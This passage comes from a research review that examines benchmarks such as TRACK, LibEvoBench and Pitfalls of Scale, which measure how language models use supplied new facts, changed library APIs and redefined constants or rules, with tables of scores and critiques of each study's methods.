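| Ruiz runs the company. She was born in Seville. | Seville | No | No | No |
| Ruiz runs the company. She was born in Cádiz. | Spain | No | Yes | No |

The second reply is correct only by luck, and such cases may be common. GPT-4.1-mini answered 49.8% of the WIKI questions correctly closed-book, but its Holistic Pass was 22.9%. Some WIKI answers are languages, countries or sports, so a chain that starts from the wrong person can easily end at the right answer. Part of the difference is probably due to replies that leave a step unstated, which also fail.

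Language models do the grading. In CODE, a program passes Full Knowledge Entailment if it calls every required function with valid arguments, even if it then misuses the results. To judge whether each program was correct, Feng and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the reference solution and asked whether the program would pass the unit tests. The paper's main text says that the unit tests themselves decide this, but according to an appendix, the researchers had trouble setting up the test environments. They don't report how often GPT-5-mini was right, so the CODE scores are estimates of whether the programs work.

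### What the methods achieved

The table shows Holistic Pass, in per cent, for the largest model tested from each family.

| Model | Part | Closed-book | Appending | Fine-tuning | MeLLo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B | WIKI | 10.3 | 77.7 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| Qwen-3 8B | CODE | 27.2 | 27.8 | 28.5 | 24.8 |
| Qwen-3 8B | MATH | 68.8 | 70.7 | 68.7 | 49.5 |
| Llama-3.2 11B | WIKI | 12.5 | 13.1 | 12.7 | 11.0 |
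| Llama-3.2 11B | CODE | 18.7 | 18.1 | 19.1 | 9.4 |
| Llama-3.2 11B | MATH | 34.8 | 33.4 | 32.6 | 20.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | WIKI | 22.9 | 70.8 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1-mini | CODE | 35.9 | 36.8 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1-mini | MATH | 79.3 | 86.4 | – | – |

The 95% confidence intervals for these figures extend 2.5 to 4.3 points either way, so most of the differences could be due to chance, and differences of a few tenths are too small to interpret. By definition, Holistic Pass can't exceed Full Knowledge Entailment, but in several published rows it is up to 0.3 points higher, perhaps because the figures are averages over resampled questions.

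Appending raised Holistic Pass above the closed-book baseline, with intervals that don't overlap, in five of 21 comparisons (seven models on three parts). Four of the five are on WIKI, for GPT-4.1-mini and the three Qwen-3 models, and the fifth is on MATH, for GPT-4.1-mini.

Feng and colleagues warn in their abstract that supplying updated facts can make a model do worse than supplying none. The evidence for this is weak when the facts are simply appended. Holistic Pass fell in five of the 21 comparisons, by at most 1.6 points, and every fall lies within the confidence intervals. Because both settings use the same questions, a test that paired the two results for each question could detect smaller changes, but the paper doesn't report one. The clear falls came from other methods. MeLLo lowered Qwen-3 8B's score on MATH by 19 points and halved Llama-3.2 11B's score on CODE, and some models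 also did worse when they reasoned at length.

### Counting only the questions with gaps

If a model already knows every fact behind a question, there is nothing to append, and the open-book prompt is almost the same as the closed-book one. TRACK includes these questions in its averages, which makes the effect of supplying facts look smaller. An appendix gives the scores without them. Both sets of scores and the number of questions with gaps are enough to estimate each model's closed-book score on the questions where it knew everything. The last column of the table shows this estimate, again as Holistic Pass.

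| Model | Part | Questions with gaps: closed-book | Questions with gaps: appending | Questions without gaps: closed-book (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B | WIKI | 3.6 | 77.3 | 83 |
| Qwen-3 8B | CODE | 25.1 | 25.1 | 31 |
| Qwen-3 8B | MATH | 59.0 | 60.2 | 82 |
| Llama-3.2 11B | WIKI | 4.5 | 4.8 | 62 |
| Llama-3.2 11B | CODE | 19.6 | 15.1 | 18 |
| Llama-3.2 11B | MATH | 27.2 | 25.9 | 54 |
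| GPT-4.1-mini | WIKI | 7.3 | 74.8 | 64 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | CODE | 34.5 | 39.5 | 36 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | MATH | 69.3 | 86.4 | 87 |

Counting only the questions with gaps hardly changes how the methods rank, but it can greatly change the size of the gains. On MATH, appending the facts raised GPT-4.1-mini's score by 17.1 points on questions with gaps, compared with 7.1 on all 500. With the facts supplied, the model did as well on those questions as on the ones where it had known everything, which is about the most one could expect from an update.

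On CODE, missing facts seem to have made little difference. GPT-4.1-mini scored about 36% when it knew every function and 34.5% when it didn't. If knowing the functions barely helps, no method of supplying them can help much, so the flat CODE scores are poor evidence that models reject new facts. The wording of the problems may also keep the scores flat. Feng and colleagues say the CODE and MATH problems explicitly tell the model to use the required functions or procedures. If the problem text names them, the closed-book model already has part of the information that appending the facts would add.

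On WIKI, GPT-4.1-mini did better on questions where it received missing facts (74.8%) than on questions where it supposedly needed none (about 64%). This fits TRACK's lenient definition of a known fact and is another reason to supply every fact a question needs.

The last column is an imperfect target for the others. Questions with more steps are more likely to have a gap and are probably harder even without one. The WIKI estimate for Qwen-3 8B is also based on only 42 questions.

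### When a supplied fact contains the answer

Feng and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark for injecting the final answers, but TRACK partly shares this weakness. If a model doesn't know the last fact in a WIKI chain, the prompt supplies that fact, which contains the answer. In the ferry example, the prompt might include "Ana Ruiz was born in the city of Cádiz."

A model that lacked both facts would receive the whole chain and only have to put it in order. This is harder than copying one sentence, but it differs from combining a supplied fact with remembered ones, which Yamin and colleagues found so difficult for models. The 77.7% score therefore probably overstates how well Qwen-3 8B can reason from a new fact to something it has to remember, but the paper doesn't report how often the last fact was supplied or how the scores differ when it wasn't.

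In MATH, the facts often include intermediate results and sometimes the final answer. The instructions for generating these facts include an example of subtraction in base 9, where the last "fact" states the answer. A model that copied such sentences should gain a lot, so it is odd that Qwen-3 8B gained only 1.2 points on questions with gaps.

The separate scores may explain why. Qwen-3 8B answered 78.3% of these questions correctly without the supplied facts and 82.0% with them appended, but its reasoning contained every listed fact in only about 61% of cases either way. Holistic Pass on MATH therefore depends heavily on whether the model follows the reference solution step by step. GPT-4.1-mini has a similar but smaller gap, with 99.3% of answers correct and a Holistic Pass of 86.4%. Answer Pass is enough here if only correct answers matter, but checking whether a model followed a required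 procedure takes the stricter Holistic Pass.

### Why fine-tuning changed so little

Fine-tuning left every score for Qwen-3 8B and Llama-3.2 11B within about two points of the baseline, which suggests that the training hardly changed the models.

The set-up makes this likely. Each question has its own missing facts, which implies a separate short training run for each. A WIKI question depends on four facts on average, so a typical run would use no more than four sentences, repeated four times each. Abonizio's team, discussed below, trained on up to 40 rewritten versions of each document, and Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents per fact. Which matrices were trained may also have mattered, since Kaplan and colleagues found that a model learned only 1% of new facts when they trained its attention weights alone.

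Feng and colleagues don't report whether the fine-tuned models could repeat the new facts when asked for them directly, so it's unclear whether the models failed to learn the facts or learned them but didn't use them. A model that hasn't learned a fact needs more training on it, whereas a model that can recite the fact but doesn't use it needs examples of its use.

The paper also mentions no paraphrases, reversed statements or worked inferences in the training data, although earlier experiments found that such additions help. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) tests much richer training with Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B. Its method presents each new fact in a background story and prompts the original model for related facts it has already learned. It then generates questions that require combining the old facts with the new one, and trains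 a student model on a teacher model's reasoning about them. The paper reports substantially better results on multi-hop questions that depend on the new facts. TRACK's result therefore shows that a few passes over bare sentences are not enough, but it is much weaker evidence about fine-tuning in general.

### Why MeLLo did worse than the prompt

Retrieval was unusually easy in this setting because the store held only the handful of sentences stating the missing facts for one question. Appending gave the model those same sentences, yet Qwen-3 8B scored 67 points higher on WIKI with appending than with retrieval. Most of that gap must have come from the other steps, when the model wrote the subquestions, answered them or combined the answers.

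The final prompt may have made such errors worse. Its worked example includes the statement that the subquestions and answers "have provided all of the required knowledge", which discourages the model from questioning a wrong intermediate answer. On MATH, the subquestions also seem to have disrupted otherwise sound reasoning. Qwen-3 8B's share of correct final answers fell from 85.0% to 65.3%, so the strict scoring of the reasoning can't explain the drop.

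MeLLo dates from 2023, and several later methods scored well above it on MQuAKE. TRACK includes none of them, nor a plain search that fetches facts and appends them. The store was so small that such a search could have fetched everything and matched appending exactly. The low scores are a reason to avoid MeLLo with these models, but they are not evidence against retrieval in general.

### Where the reasoning first fails

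To find out how appending fails, Feng and colleagues checked the models' reasoning for each atomic fact. They call the first required fact missing from a reply a direct failure, and count any later missing facts as error propagation, meaning the spread of a mistake rather than of a new fact. Averaged over all models, direct failures made up 7.9% to 14.6% of facts, depending on the part of the benchmark, and error propagation made up 7.6% to 32.2%.

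Feng and colleagues describe error propagation as the main way models fail and say it is most severe on WIKI. Their counting method partly explains this result. A reply can have only one direct failure but several later ones, so a reply that misses all six facts in a chain adds one direct failure and five propagated errors. They also don't test whether the first mistake caused the others. In WIKI it usually would, because a model that wrongly starts with Lund will look for Lund's birthplace. In CODE, the facts are calls to separate functions, so getting one wrong needn't affect the next.

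The average also combines very different models. With appending on WIKI, the reasoning contained every fact in 78.9% of Qwen-3 8B's replies and 13.2% of Llama-3.2 11B's, so an average of the two is far from both. An operator would learn more from the same analysis for one model, with supplied and remembered facts counted separately.

Models can also have all the right facts and still fail. With appending, GPT-4.1-mini called every required function validly in 72.7% of CODE tasks, but only 36.8% also passed the judge's check of the whole program. Feng and colleagues attribute such cases to flawed reasoning, which is fair. Writing a working program is harder than calling the right functions, and the new facts don't seem to cause the failures, because the closed-book figures are almost the same (71.9% and 35.9%).

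On WIKI, by contrast, a model that has every fact will almost certainly answer correctly, because the last fact contains the answer. Qwen-3 8B scored 78.9% on Full Knowledge Entailment and 77.7% on Holistic Pass. The loss is small mostly because of how the questions work, so it is weak evidence of the model's ability to reason.

### The unexplained gap between Llama and Qwen

Appending the new facts raised Qwen-3 8B's score on WIKI from 10.3% to 77.7%, but Llama-3.2 11B's only from 12.5% to 13.1%, with the same prompt and kind of facts. Even the smallest Qwen-3 model gained nearly 80 points. Feng and colleagues report this difference but do not explain it.

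Other Llama models usually followed a supplied sentence or passage in the tests by Jeripity Venkata and by Jiang and colleagues, so a general reluctance of Llama models to follow supplied text is not a convincing explanation. Those tests used different models and questions that needed only one fact, so Llama-3.2 11B could still have trouble with chains of facts. But its share of correct final answers on WIKI questions with gaps rose only from 25.2% to 26.6%. Some of the supplied facts presumably contained the answer, so the model apparently failed even to copy it.

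A fault in the experiment, such as failing to give the Llama models the facts in a usable form, would produce much the same scores as a real inability to use the facts. A simple recall test would help distinguish the two. If Llama-3.2 11B can't say who runs the ferry company right after a sentence that names Ruiz, the problem occurs before any reasoning. The paper doesn't report such a test, so the Llama results are weak evidence for general claims about whether models accept new facts.

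### Two comparisons with facts the models had never seen

TRACK mixes facts that contradict a model's memory with facts that are absent from it. Xu and colleagues argue that these cause different failures, because a model relies too much on its outdated memory in the first case and has no answer in the second. Their benchmark, NEXUS, explicitly covers both. Two other direct comparisons of training and retrieval use events that postdate the models' training data, so they mostly test absent facts.

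In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested three older models with about 7 billion weights. They collected Wikipedia descriptions of events in the United States in 2024 and had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 write more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions about those events. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The table shows the percentage answered correctly.

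| Model | No update | Retrieval | Training on the articles | Training on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.6 | 65.4 | 32.0 | 81.3 |
| Llama2-7B | 27.8 | 67.2 | 32.9 | 83.2 |
| Llama2-7B-Instruct | 32.6 | 75.3 | 39.2 | 88.4 |

The retrieval system fetched 20 passages, reranked them and put the best four in the prompt. For fine-tuning, the researchers trained the models on the articles for 20 passes, using LoRA on some of the attention matrices. This gained only 4 to 7 points, but the training setup may have limited the gain. The researchers split the articles into overlapping chunks of 1,000 tokens and cut training sequences to 300 tokens. If the cut applied to these chunks, the models saw at most half of the text.

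Training on questions and answers performed best, which seems to contradict TRACK, but the training and test questions were based on the same events. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training questions and GPT-4 wrote the test questions, often from the same 200-token passage, so many of them probably cover the same details. The trained models also had an added component that chose among the options, while the others had to generate the letter of an option.

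The same study's results on QASC, a set of science questions with eight options, give another reason for caution. Most of that science is old and widely known, but training on questions and answers still raised Llama2-7B's score by 41 to 47 points, depending on the subject, compared with 55 on the new events. Much of the gain on new events may therefore come from practice at this type of question. Yang and colleagues note that this kind of training can mix learning facts with learning a task. They report no confidence intervals and score only the chosen option, so a right answer based on a wrong premise gets full credit.

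Retrieval's success may also depend on the type of question. Each question here came from a single short passage, so one search could find everything needed to answer it. TRACK's WIKI questions link facts about different people and places, so answering them usually takes several searches.

Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025) ran a much smaller study, *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*. They used 117 news articles from 2023 and 2024, with four questions each, to update Llama-2-7B-chat, whose training data ended in September 2022. The model wrote free-form answers, and another language model graded them. The paper plots the accuracies but gives few exact values, so the results are best read as a ranking.

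Training on the original articles improved results modestly. Adding paraphrases helped further, and more paraphrases helped more. The best training data combined rewrites in three styles, from very simple to dense, with generated questions and answers. Training on this mix worked almost as well as retrieving whole articles, which worked nearly as well as giving the model the correct article. Retrieving short chunks was noticeably worse, about as good as training on paraphrases alone. GPT-4o wrote both the test questions and one set of training questions, so some of the training data may have resembled the test. But the rewrites also worked well without the questions, and Llama-2-7B could write useful rewrites itself.

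Abonizio and colleagues also measured how each method affected scores on seven unrelated tests. Short training slightly improved the average score, and longer training with many versions tended to lower it. Retrieval leaves the weights unchanged, but it lowered the average more than most of the training methods did because the researchers put a retrieved news article in front of every unrelated question. An operator can avoid most of this drop by searching only when a question calls for recent facts.

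### Why the results differ

Training on plain text helped little in all three comparisons. A few passes over TRACK's sentences did almost nothing, and training on unaltered articles brought small gains in the other two. In all three, models usually did much better with the relevant text in their context. The exceptions were the Llama models in TRACK and the tasks in CODE, where knowledge of the functions made little difference.

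The three studies disagree about whether training can work as well as supplying the facts in the prompt, and differences in their training data explain most of the disagreement. Training did well when the data included many versions of the information or questions similar to the test, and TRACK's data had neither. The other two studies didn't require the model to replace a belief or explain its answer, so their results are better evidence about teaching a model new events than about correcting the name of a prime minister and everything that follows from it.

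None of the three tested training and supplied text together. Abonizio and colleagues point out that the methods can be combined, and cite earlier work in which this helped. In the *MIXSD* experiments, however, ordinary fine-tuning made Qwen3-8B much worse at using facts in its prompt, so combining the methods for corrections carries a risk that wouldn't appear in tests of either one alone.

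## Updating procedures in code and mathematics

Appending facts barely changed most of TRACK's scores in code and mathematics, where many of the facts are procedures rather than names. When the prime minister changes, a model only has to replace one name with another. When a function changes, the model has to get its arguments, default values and result type right, and a program may fail if any of them is wrong. A model can therefore apply most of a change but still use the old version of one detail.

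### A new name and an old call

NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, has long had a function, `unique`, that finds the distinct values in an array. Version 2.0.0, released in June 2024, added `unique_values` for this purpose. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini the new function's documentation and asked for an example of its use.

| | Code |
|---|---|
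| Old call | `np.unique(array)` |
| New call | `np.unique_values(array)` |
| GPT-4o mini's version | `unique_values = np.unique(array)` |

The model used the new name for a variable and then called the old function. NumPy still has `unique`, so the program runs and prints the right values, and only someone who reads the code will notice. If NumPy had removed `unique`, the call would have crashed the program.

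In another case, GPT-4o mini chose the right new function, SciPy's `cubature`, which estimates integrals. It also used valid argument names, but set one argument to "genz-malek". Ashik and colleagues describe this value as invented, but it looks more like a misspelling of "genz-malik", a method that SciPy does have. The one wrong letter makes the program fail, whereas a reader would still understand a prime minister's name with a similar error.

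### 270 updates to Python libraries

Ashik and colleagues collected 270 changes that Python libraries such as NumPy, SciPy and pandas released after December 2023. In 45 of them, the library removed or deprecated a function and recommended a replacement, while 128 modified an existing function and 97 added a new one. The researchers asked 11 models for a short program demonstrating each change. The prompt contained a brief description of the change, either alone or with the function's full documentation.

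To measure success, the researchers first had GPT-5 mini judge whether each program made at least some use of the update (its judgments matched human labels 91.4% of the time). They then ran the programs that passed, using the exact library version that introduced the change. The published run rate therefore leaves out programs that ignored the update. The last column below includes them, using counts from the paper's detailed results.

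| Prompt | Adopted the update | Ran, among those that adopted it | Adopted it and ran, among all programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 74.64% | 42.55% | about 34% |
| Description and documentation | 92.87% | 66.36% | about 58% |
| The same, plus step-by-step reasoning and a self-check | about 95% | about 74% | about 67% |

About a third of the programs used the update and ran when the model was given only a description of it. Documentation helped most, which makes sense because a sentence saying that a function is new doesn't tell the model what arguments it takes.

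The paper reports its improvements as relative changes, which makes them look larger. For example, it reports the rise in the run rate from 42.55% to 66.36%, a gain of 24 percentage points, as a 56% improvement.

Many of these updates don't contradict anything the models had learned. A new function usually adds to what they know, although `unique_values` shows that a model may still use a familiar function instead. Many of the recommended replacements were older than the models' training cutoffs, so the models only had to choose a function they already knew.

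### Why modified functions cause trouble

Modified functions had the lowest rates even with full documentation. The models adopted 87.14% of these changes, and 58.19% of the programs that adopted them ran. When a function keeps its name, the old way of calling it still looks right. For example, `np.array(values, copy=False)` used to tell NumPy to copy the data only if necessary. Since version 2.0, the same call raises an error if a copy is necessary, and the old behaviour requires `copy=None`. A model that has seen many examples of the old call has to change one word in a familiar line.

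The lower adoption rate is fairly consistent across models, but the average run rate depends heavily on CodeLlama-13B, where only 14.29% of the programs for modified functions ran. Without that model, the average would be about 63% for both modified and new functions. All four models in the DeepSeek-R1 family had more trouble with new functions than with modified ones.

Documentation didn't always help with modified functions either. GPT-4o mini wrote 94 working programs for them when given only the description and 87 when also given the documentation. Ashik and colleagues don't discuss this drop, which is small enough that it could be due to chance.

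### What a self-check repairs

For the self-check, Ashik and colleagues gave the model a list of things to verify after it wrote the code. When replacing a removed function, for instance, the model had to check that the old function no longer appeared, the new one had all its required parameters and no argument was invented. If any check failed, the model had to rewrite the program.

Together with step-by-step reasoning, this raised the run rate by 11.33% in relative terms, from 66.36% to about 74%. Reasoning alone raised the rate by less than two points, so most of the gain came after the researchers added the self-check. The rate rose by about 10 points for modified functions and 11 for new ones, but by less than 2 for replacements. Nearly half of the gain for modified functions came from CodeLlama-13B, whose rate recovered from 14% to 64%.

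The models returned only the final program, so it's unclear whether they went through the list. They also couldn't run the code. An operator who can run it should, because an error message gives the model information it doesn't get from rereading its own work.

Even with the self-check, 195 of the 2,970 programs did not apply the update. GPT-5 mini sorted these failures by cause. Of these programs, 42.1% left out what the update required, 16.4% used only the old function, and 12.3% mixed old and new. When models failed to use a newly added function, they most often called one that doesn't exist.

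Another 781 programs used the update but didn't run. Wrong parameters caused 26.6% of these failures, and false assumptions about the function's behaviour, such as what it returns, caused 16%. But 47.9% were unrelated to the update, mostly syntax errors and similar mistakes. Mistakes related to the update therefore caused about a fifth of all programs to fail, and weak programming caused many of the other failures.

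These figures may also leave out some failures, because any program that runs without an error passes. A model that misunderstands a changed default value could write a program that runs but gives the wrong answer.

### Current models still mix up versions

Ashik and colleagues chose 11 older models, trained on data from before December 2023, so that the updates would be new to the models. Repeating the study with current models is difficult because they have already seen all but a few of the changes. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), some developers now state training cutoffs as late as June 2026, which leaves only a few months of material for such tests.

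Newer models have a different problem. Their training data covers many versions of each library, and they have to use the right one for the project. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested this with about 124,000 questions on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. The models had to fill in a missing call in real code, name a function from its description, or write out a function's parameters. They had no tools and didn't reason before answering. The table compares functions that stayed the same in every version with functions that a library added, removed or modified.

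| Model | Score on unchanged functions | Score on changed functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 |

The gap is much smaller than the failure rates in the study of older models, but the two tests measure different things. The gap was widest for recent versions, perhaps partly because people have written less about recently changed functions, so the models have had fewer examples to learn from.

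Stating the required version in the prompt changed some of the models' answers but left their accuracy about the same. A description of the missing function, without its name, raised scores by 10 to 20 points. Cipollone and colleagues take this as evidence that documentation works, but such a description mainly tells the model which function the programmer wanted. It doesn't test whether the model would follow a new list of parameters that contradicts the one it remembers.

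When the models named the wrong function, they either made up a name that appears in no version or chose a different function from the requested version, often a common one found in nearly every version, as GPT-4o mini did with `unique`. They almost never named a function that existed only in another version. Confusion between versions was easier to see when the models had to list parameters, where 6% to 14% of the answers belonged to another version. Cipollone and colleagues point out that an assistant that can look things up may not do so here, because the code runs and nothing indicates that the model's knowledge is out of date.

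Recent training data doesn't solve the problem either. *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions* (2026) compares models on three versions of Qiskit, a library for programming quantum computers. Even models whose training data probably covered all three solved only 21% to 51% of the tasks for the middle version. A project on an older version may therefore get worse help than one on the newest.

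### Supplying a map of the changes

To convert existing code, a model needs information on how each old function relates to its successor. *KCoEvo* (Kang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph that links functions across versions and labels each link, for example as a renaming or a move to another part of the library. The model first uses the graph to plan a path from the old call to the new one, then writes the code.

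With the graph, DeepSeek-V3's score for converting code between major versions rose from 59.52% to 96.83%. Its score for converting code from a minor version to a major one rose from 9.26% to 75.00%. The scores come from rule-based checks, such as whether the code contains the right function and number of arguments, so they don't measure whether the programs ran.

The gains are large because the graph supplies most of the answer. This also makes the graph useful to an operator, who can derive the links by comparing the code of two releases. However, the method can help only where it finds the right counterpart. A function can change its behaviour while keeping its name and parameters, as `np.array` did, and the graph would need to record that change separately.

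### Training on changed functions

CodeUpdateArena, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether model editing can teach a model that a function has changed. Cipollone and colleagues note that such benchmarks are curated by hand, so they cover only a few hundred changes.

*NovelAPIBench* (2026) is larger, with 1,670 tasks for a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder. When the prompt contained no documentation, training on the function that a task requires worked better than training on other functions. This suggests that the models learned something about the particular function, not only how to use unfamiliar libraries in general.

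But only 17.6% of those tasks involve an existing function whose signature (its name and list of parameters) changed. Most of the others involve new functions, so the benchmark is better evidence about adding missing knowledge than about replacing old knowledge. An operator who trains a model on a modified function should test the model separately on that function and include tasks where the old call would give a different result.

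### Correcting a step and changing a rule

In mathematics, a model may need a correction because it made a mistake. If it expands (x + 3)² as x² + 9 and someone supplies the missing 6x, the correction agrees with nearly everything the model learned about algebra, so the model mainly has to accept the new line and redo the steps that follow. Most of the facts in TRACK's MATH questions are of this kind. When a prompt instead changes the meaning of a symbol or unit, the model has to suppress a rule that is correct everywhere else.

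Changed rules and faulty steps need separate tests, but most experiments cover only changed rules. The nearest evidence on faulty steps comes from software agents. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines small models that repeat a command just after seeing it fail. It separates the tendency to copy the failed command from the effect of reading the error message. Larger models copied less but didn't make better use of the message. If this carries over to mathematics, it would be better to remove a faulty step from the prompt than to leave it there with a correction underneath, but none of these studies tested that.

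Arithmetic in unusual number bases is an early example of a changed rule. In 2023, Wu and colleagues found that language models good at addition in base 10 did much worse in other bases. In base 9, 46 + 35 is 82. The last digits, 6 and 5, add up to eleven, which is one nine and two ones, so the model has to write 2 and carry 1. If it carries at ten, as in base 10, it writes 81. The rest of the calculation is the same, so the error is easy to miss.

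### One problem with two kinds of hectare

In *Pitfalls of Scale*, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) gave 19 models new values for 15 constants, such as π and the speed of light, and for common units. In one problem, the model must give the area in hectares of a triangular plot with a base of 300 metres and a height of 350 metres. One version of the prompt redefines a hectare as 10,500 square metres instead of the usual 10,000.

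| Step | Ordinary hectare | Redefined hectare |
|---|---|---|
| Area of the triangle | 300 × 350 / 2 = 52,500 m² | 300 × 350 / 2 = 52,500 m² |
| Square metres in a hectare | 10,000 | 10,500 |
| Answer | 5.25 hectares | 5 hectares |

The redefinition changes only the last step. A model can repeat the new definition, do the triangle calculation correctly and still divide by 10,000. Stringli and colleagues call an answer "anchored" if it would have been right before the redefinition, as 5.25 would have been here.

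The questions about constants had three levels, with examples such as the first digit of π, π times 3, and the surface area of the Earth. The table shows how often three models gave anchored answers when responding in their own words. The first three columns use the most extreme new values, such as π = −10. In the last column, the prompt replaced one constant with another, such as π with Planck's constant.

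| Model | First digit | Short calculation | Several steps | Several steps, constants swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 33% | 27% | 53% | 73% |
| Llama 3 405B | 0% | 0% | 27% | 53% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 13% | 40% |

Each percentage is based on only 15 questions, so one answer changes it by almost 7 points. Still, all three models reverted most often when the problem had several steps. Llama 3 405B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet never reverted on the two easier levels, so they had understood the instruction. Swapped constants were harder, perhaps because the prompt gave only the name of a second familiar constant, so the model had to recall its value.

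Some of the anchored answers are reasonable. Redefining π as 4.5 in a prompt changes the result of 4πr² for the Earth's surface area from about 510 million to 731 million square kilometres, but it doesn't change the size of the planet, and a model may know the area without calculating it. Other questions are even stranger, such as one that redefines zero as 5 × 10³⁰ and asks for a limit as x approaches 0. The units are a better test because people really can redefine a hectare. The models reverted less often on those questions.

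Stringli and colleagues also conclude that better reasoners revert more, since models that solved more of the original multi-step problems gave more anchored answers. This pattern results partly from how anchored answers are defined. A model that can't solve the original problem is unlikely to give its correct answer after the redefinition, so it will rarely count as anchored.

Showing the models worked examples of redefinitions reduced anchoring most often, and gave the best result for about half of the models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably help. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) had already shown anchoring in older models with a similar task, which redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit.

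A model may also move only part of the way towards a new value. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given* (2026) tests eight models that estimate physical quantities from video, given a reference scale. When the supplied scale grew tenfold, a typical model's answers grew only about fivefold. Such answers match neither the old value nor the new one, so the influence of memory would go undetected in a test that checks only for the old value.

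### When a model restores the familiar problem

Models can also replace a whole problem with a better-known version. For *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered 84 competition problems in mathematics so that the usual solution no longer worked, and made 80 questions by simplifying well-known puzzles. In one puzzle, based on the classic Fibonacci problem about a growing rabbit population, the first pair is permanently infertile, so the population doesn't grow. A reasoning model interpreted "permanently" as "temporarily" and produced the Fibonacci numbers.

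The table shows the percentage of correct answers from four models whose extended reasoning can be switched on or off. The mathematics columns use 34 problems adapted from AIME, an American competition.

| Model | Altered AIME, off | Altered AIME, on | Altered puzzles, off | Altered puzzles, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43 | 30 | 68 | 37 |
| Qwen3-235B | 43 | 21 | 65 | 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52 | 46 | 66 | 66 |
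| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 47 | 73 | 53 |

Extended reasoning clearly hurt the Qwen models, while most of the differences for Gemini and Claude on AIME are small enough to be due to chance. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B solved 73% of the original AIME problems, so a lack of mathematical ability doesn't explain its score of 30% on the altered ones.

Jang and colleagues used a language model to check whether the early part of each answer took account of the altered condition, so that they could separate misreading the condition from reverting later. Among the answers that did take account of it, Qwen3-32B got 33% right with extended reasoning and 45% without it. The model therefore often used the altered condition at first and later dropped it.

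The model failed to adapt to altered problems in three ways. It reinterpreted a clear condition to fit the familiar problem, assumed that the user had made a typing error, or followed only part of the instructions. Assuming an error can be reasonable, because a user whose version of a famous puzzle differs by one word may well have copied it wrongly.

A hint could tell the model that the text contained no errors and that it should follow the instructions. The best of three hints raised Qwen3-32B's score on the altered AIME problems from 30% to 43%, and didn't lower its score on the originals. That is a useful gain from one added instruction, although Jang and colleagues emphasise that the model kept reverting. Cutting the reasoning short raised the score on the altered problems further, to 51%, but lowered the score on the originals from 73% to 29%.

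### Right direction, wrong number

Current models still revert to what they have learned when they have to calculate with unfamiliar rules. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on invented physics. In one world, every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% per second. The models saw only observations, such as a spring whose swing falls from 10 cm to 3.7 cm in 100 seconds. They had to work out the rule, write it down and use it to make predictions.

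All 60 numerical predictions had the right direction, but 23 had the wrong size. Zhang found that the models often treated energy as the thing that decays and then calculated the other quantities from it, as in ordinary physics. The energy of a spring depends on the square of its swing. If the energy shrinks by 1% per second, the swing after 100 seconds is

10 × √(0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 6.1 cm,

whereas the rule of this world gives 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.7 cm. A reader who checks only whether the model accepts that the spring slows down would miss the error.

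The models had to discover the new rule before they could follow it, so this experiment tests both abilities. In 8 of the 15 trials, the model's first set of rules was inadequate, so some wrong numbers may come from a badly inferred rule instead of old physics. In a simpler world where force equals mass times velocity (instead of acceleration), none of the 45 numerical predictions combined the right direction with a number from ordinary physics. These models may therefore be able to handle one changed equation but have more difficulty with a rule that affects several areas of physics at once.

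The models were also poor at finding their own mistakes. In each of the three worlds Zhang tested, they reported no earlier error in at least two thirds of the trials that contained one. The self-check for library updates worked better, although it used weaker models. One likely reason is that those models were told exactly what to look for and given the documentation to compare against, while Zhang's had only their own earlier answers. For the redefined hectare, it would be useful to ask the model which number it divided by, since it could easily miss a wrong divisor if asked only to look for mistakes.

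## How the number of facts, model size and longer reasoning change the result

In most of the tests so far, the model received a few facts chosen for one question. In practice, an operator may have hundreds of corrections in the same prompt, and has to choose a model size and whether to let the model reason at length. TRACK varies the number of facts, the model size and the amount of reasoning.

### Pooling the facts of many questions

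Feng and colleagues pooled the missing facts for 10, 100 or all 500 questions and gave the model the whole pool with each question, so most facts in a large pool are distractors. Their project website describes the pool sizes as numbers of facts, but they are numbers of questions. The table shows Holistic Pass on WIKI, in per cent.

| Model | Method | 1 question | 10 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
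| Qwen-3 1.7B | Appending | 83.6 | 59.3 | 46.7 | 22.2 |
| Qwen-3 4B | Appending | 80.5 | 75.5 | 67.0 | 58.8 |
| Qwen-3 8B | Appending | 77.7 | 62.3 | 57.0 | 51.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Appending | 70.8 | 69.8 | 71.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama-3.2 11B | Appending | 13.1 | 12.2 | 12.3 | 14.2 |
| Qwen-3 4B | MeLLo | 7.9 | 9.6 | 17.4 | 26.6 |
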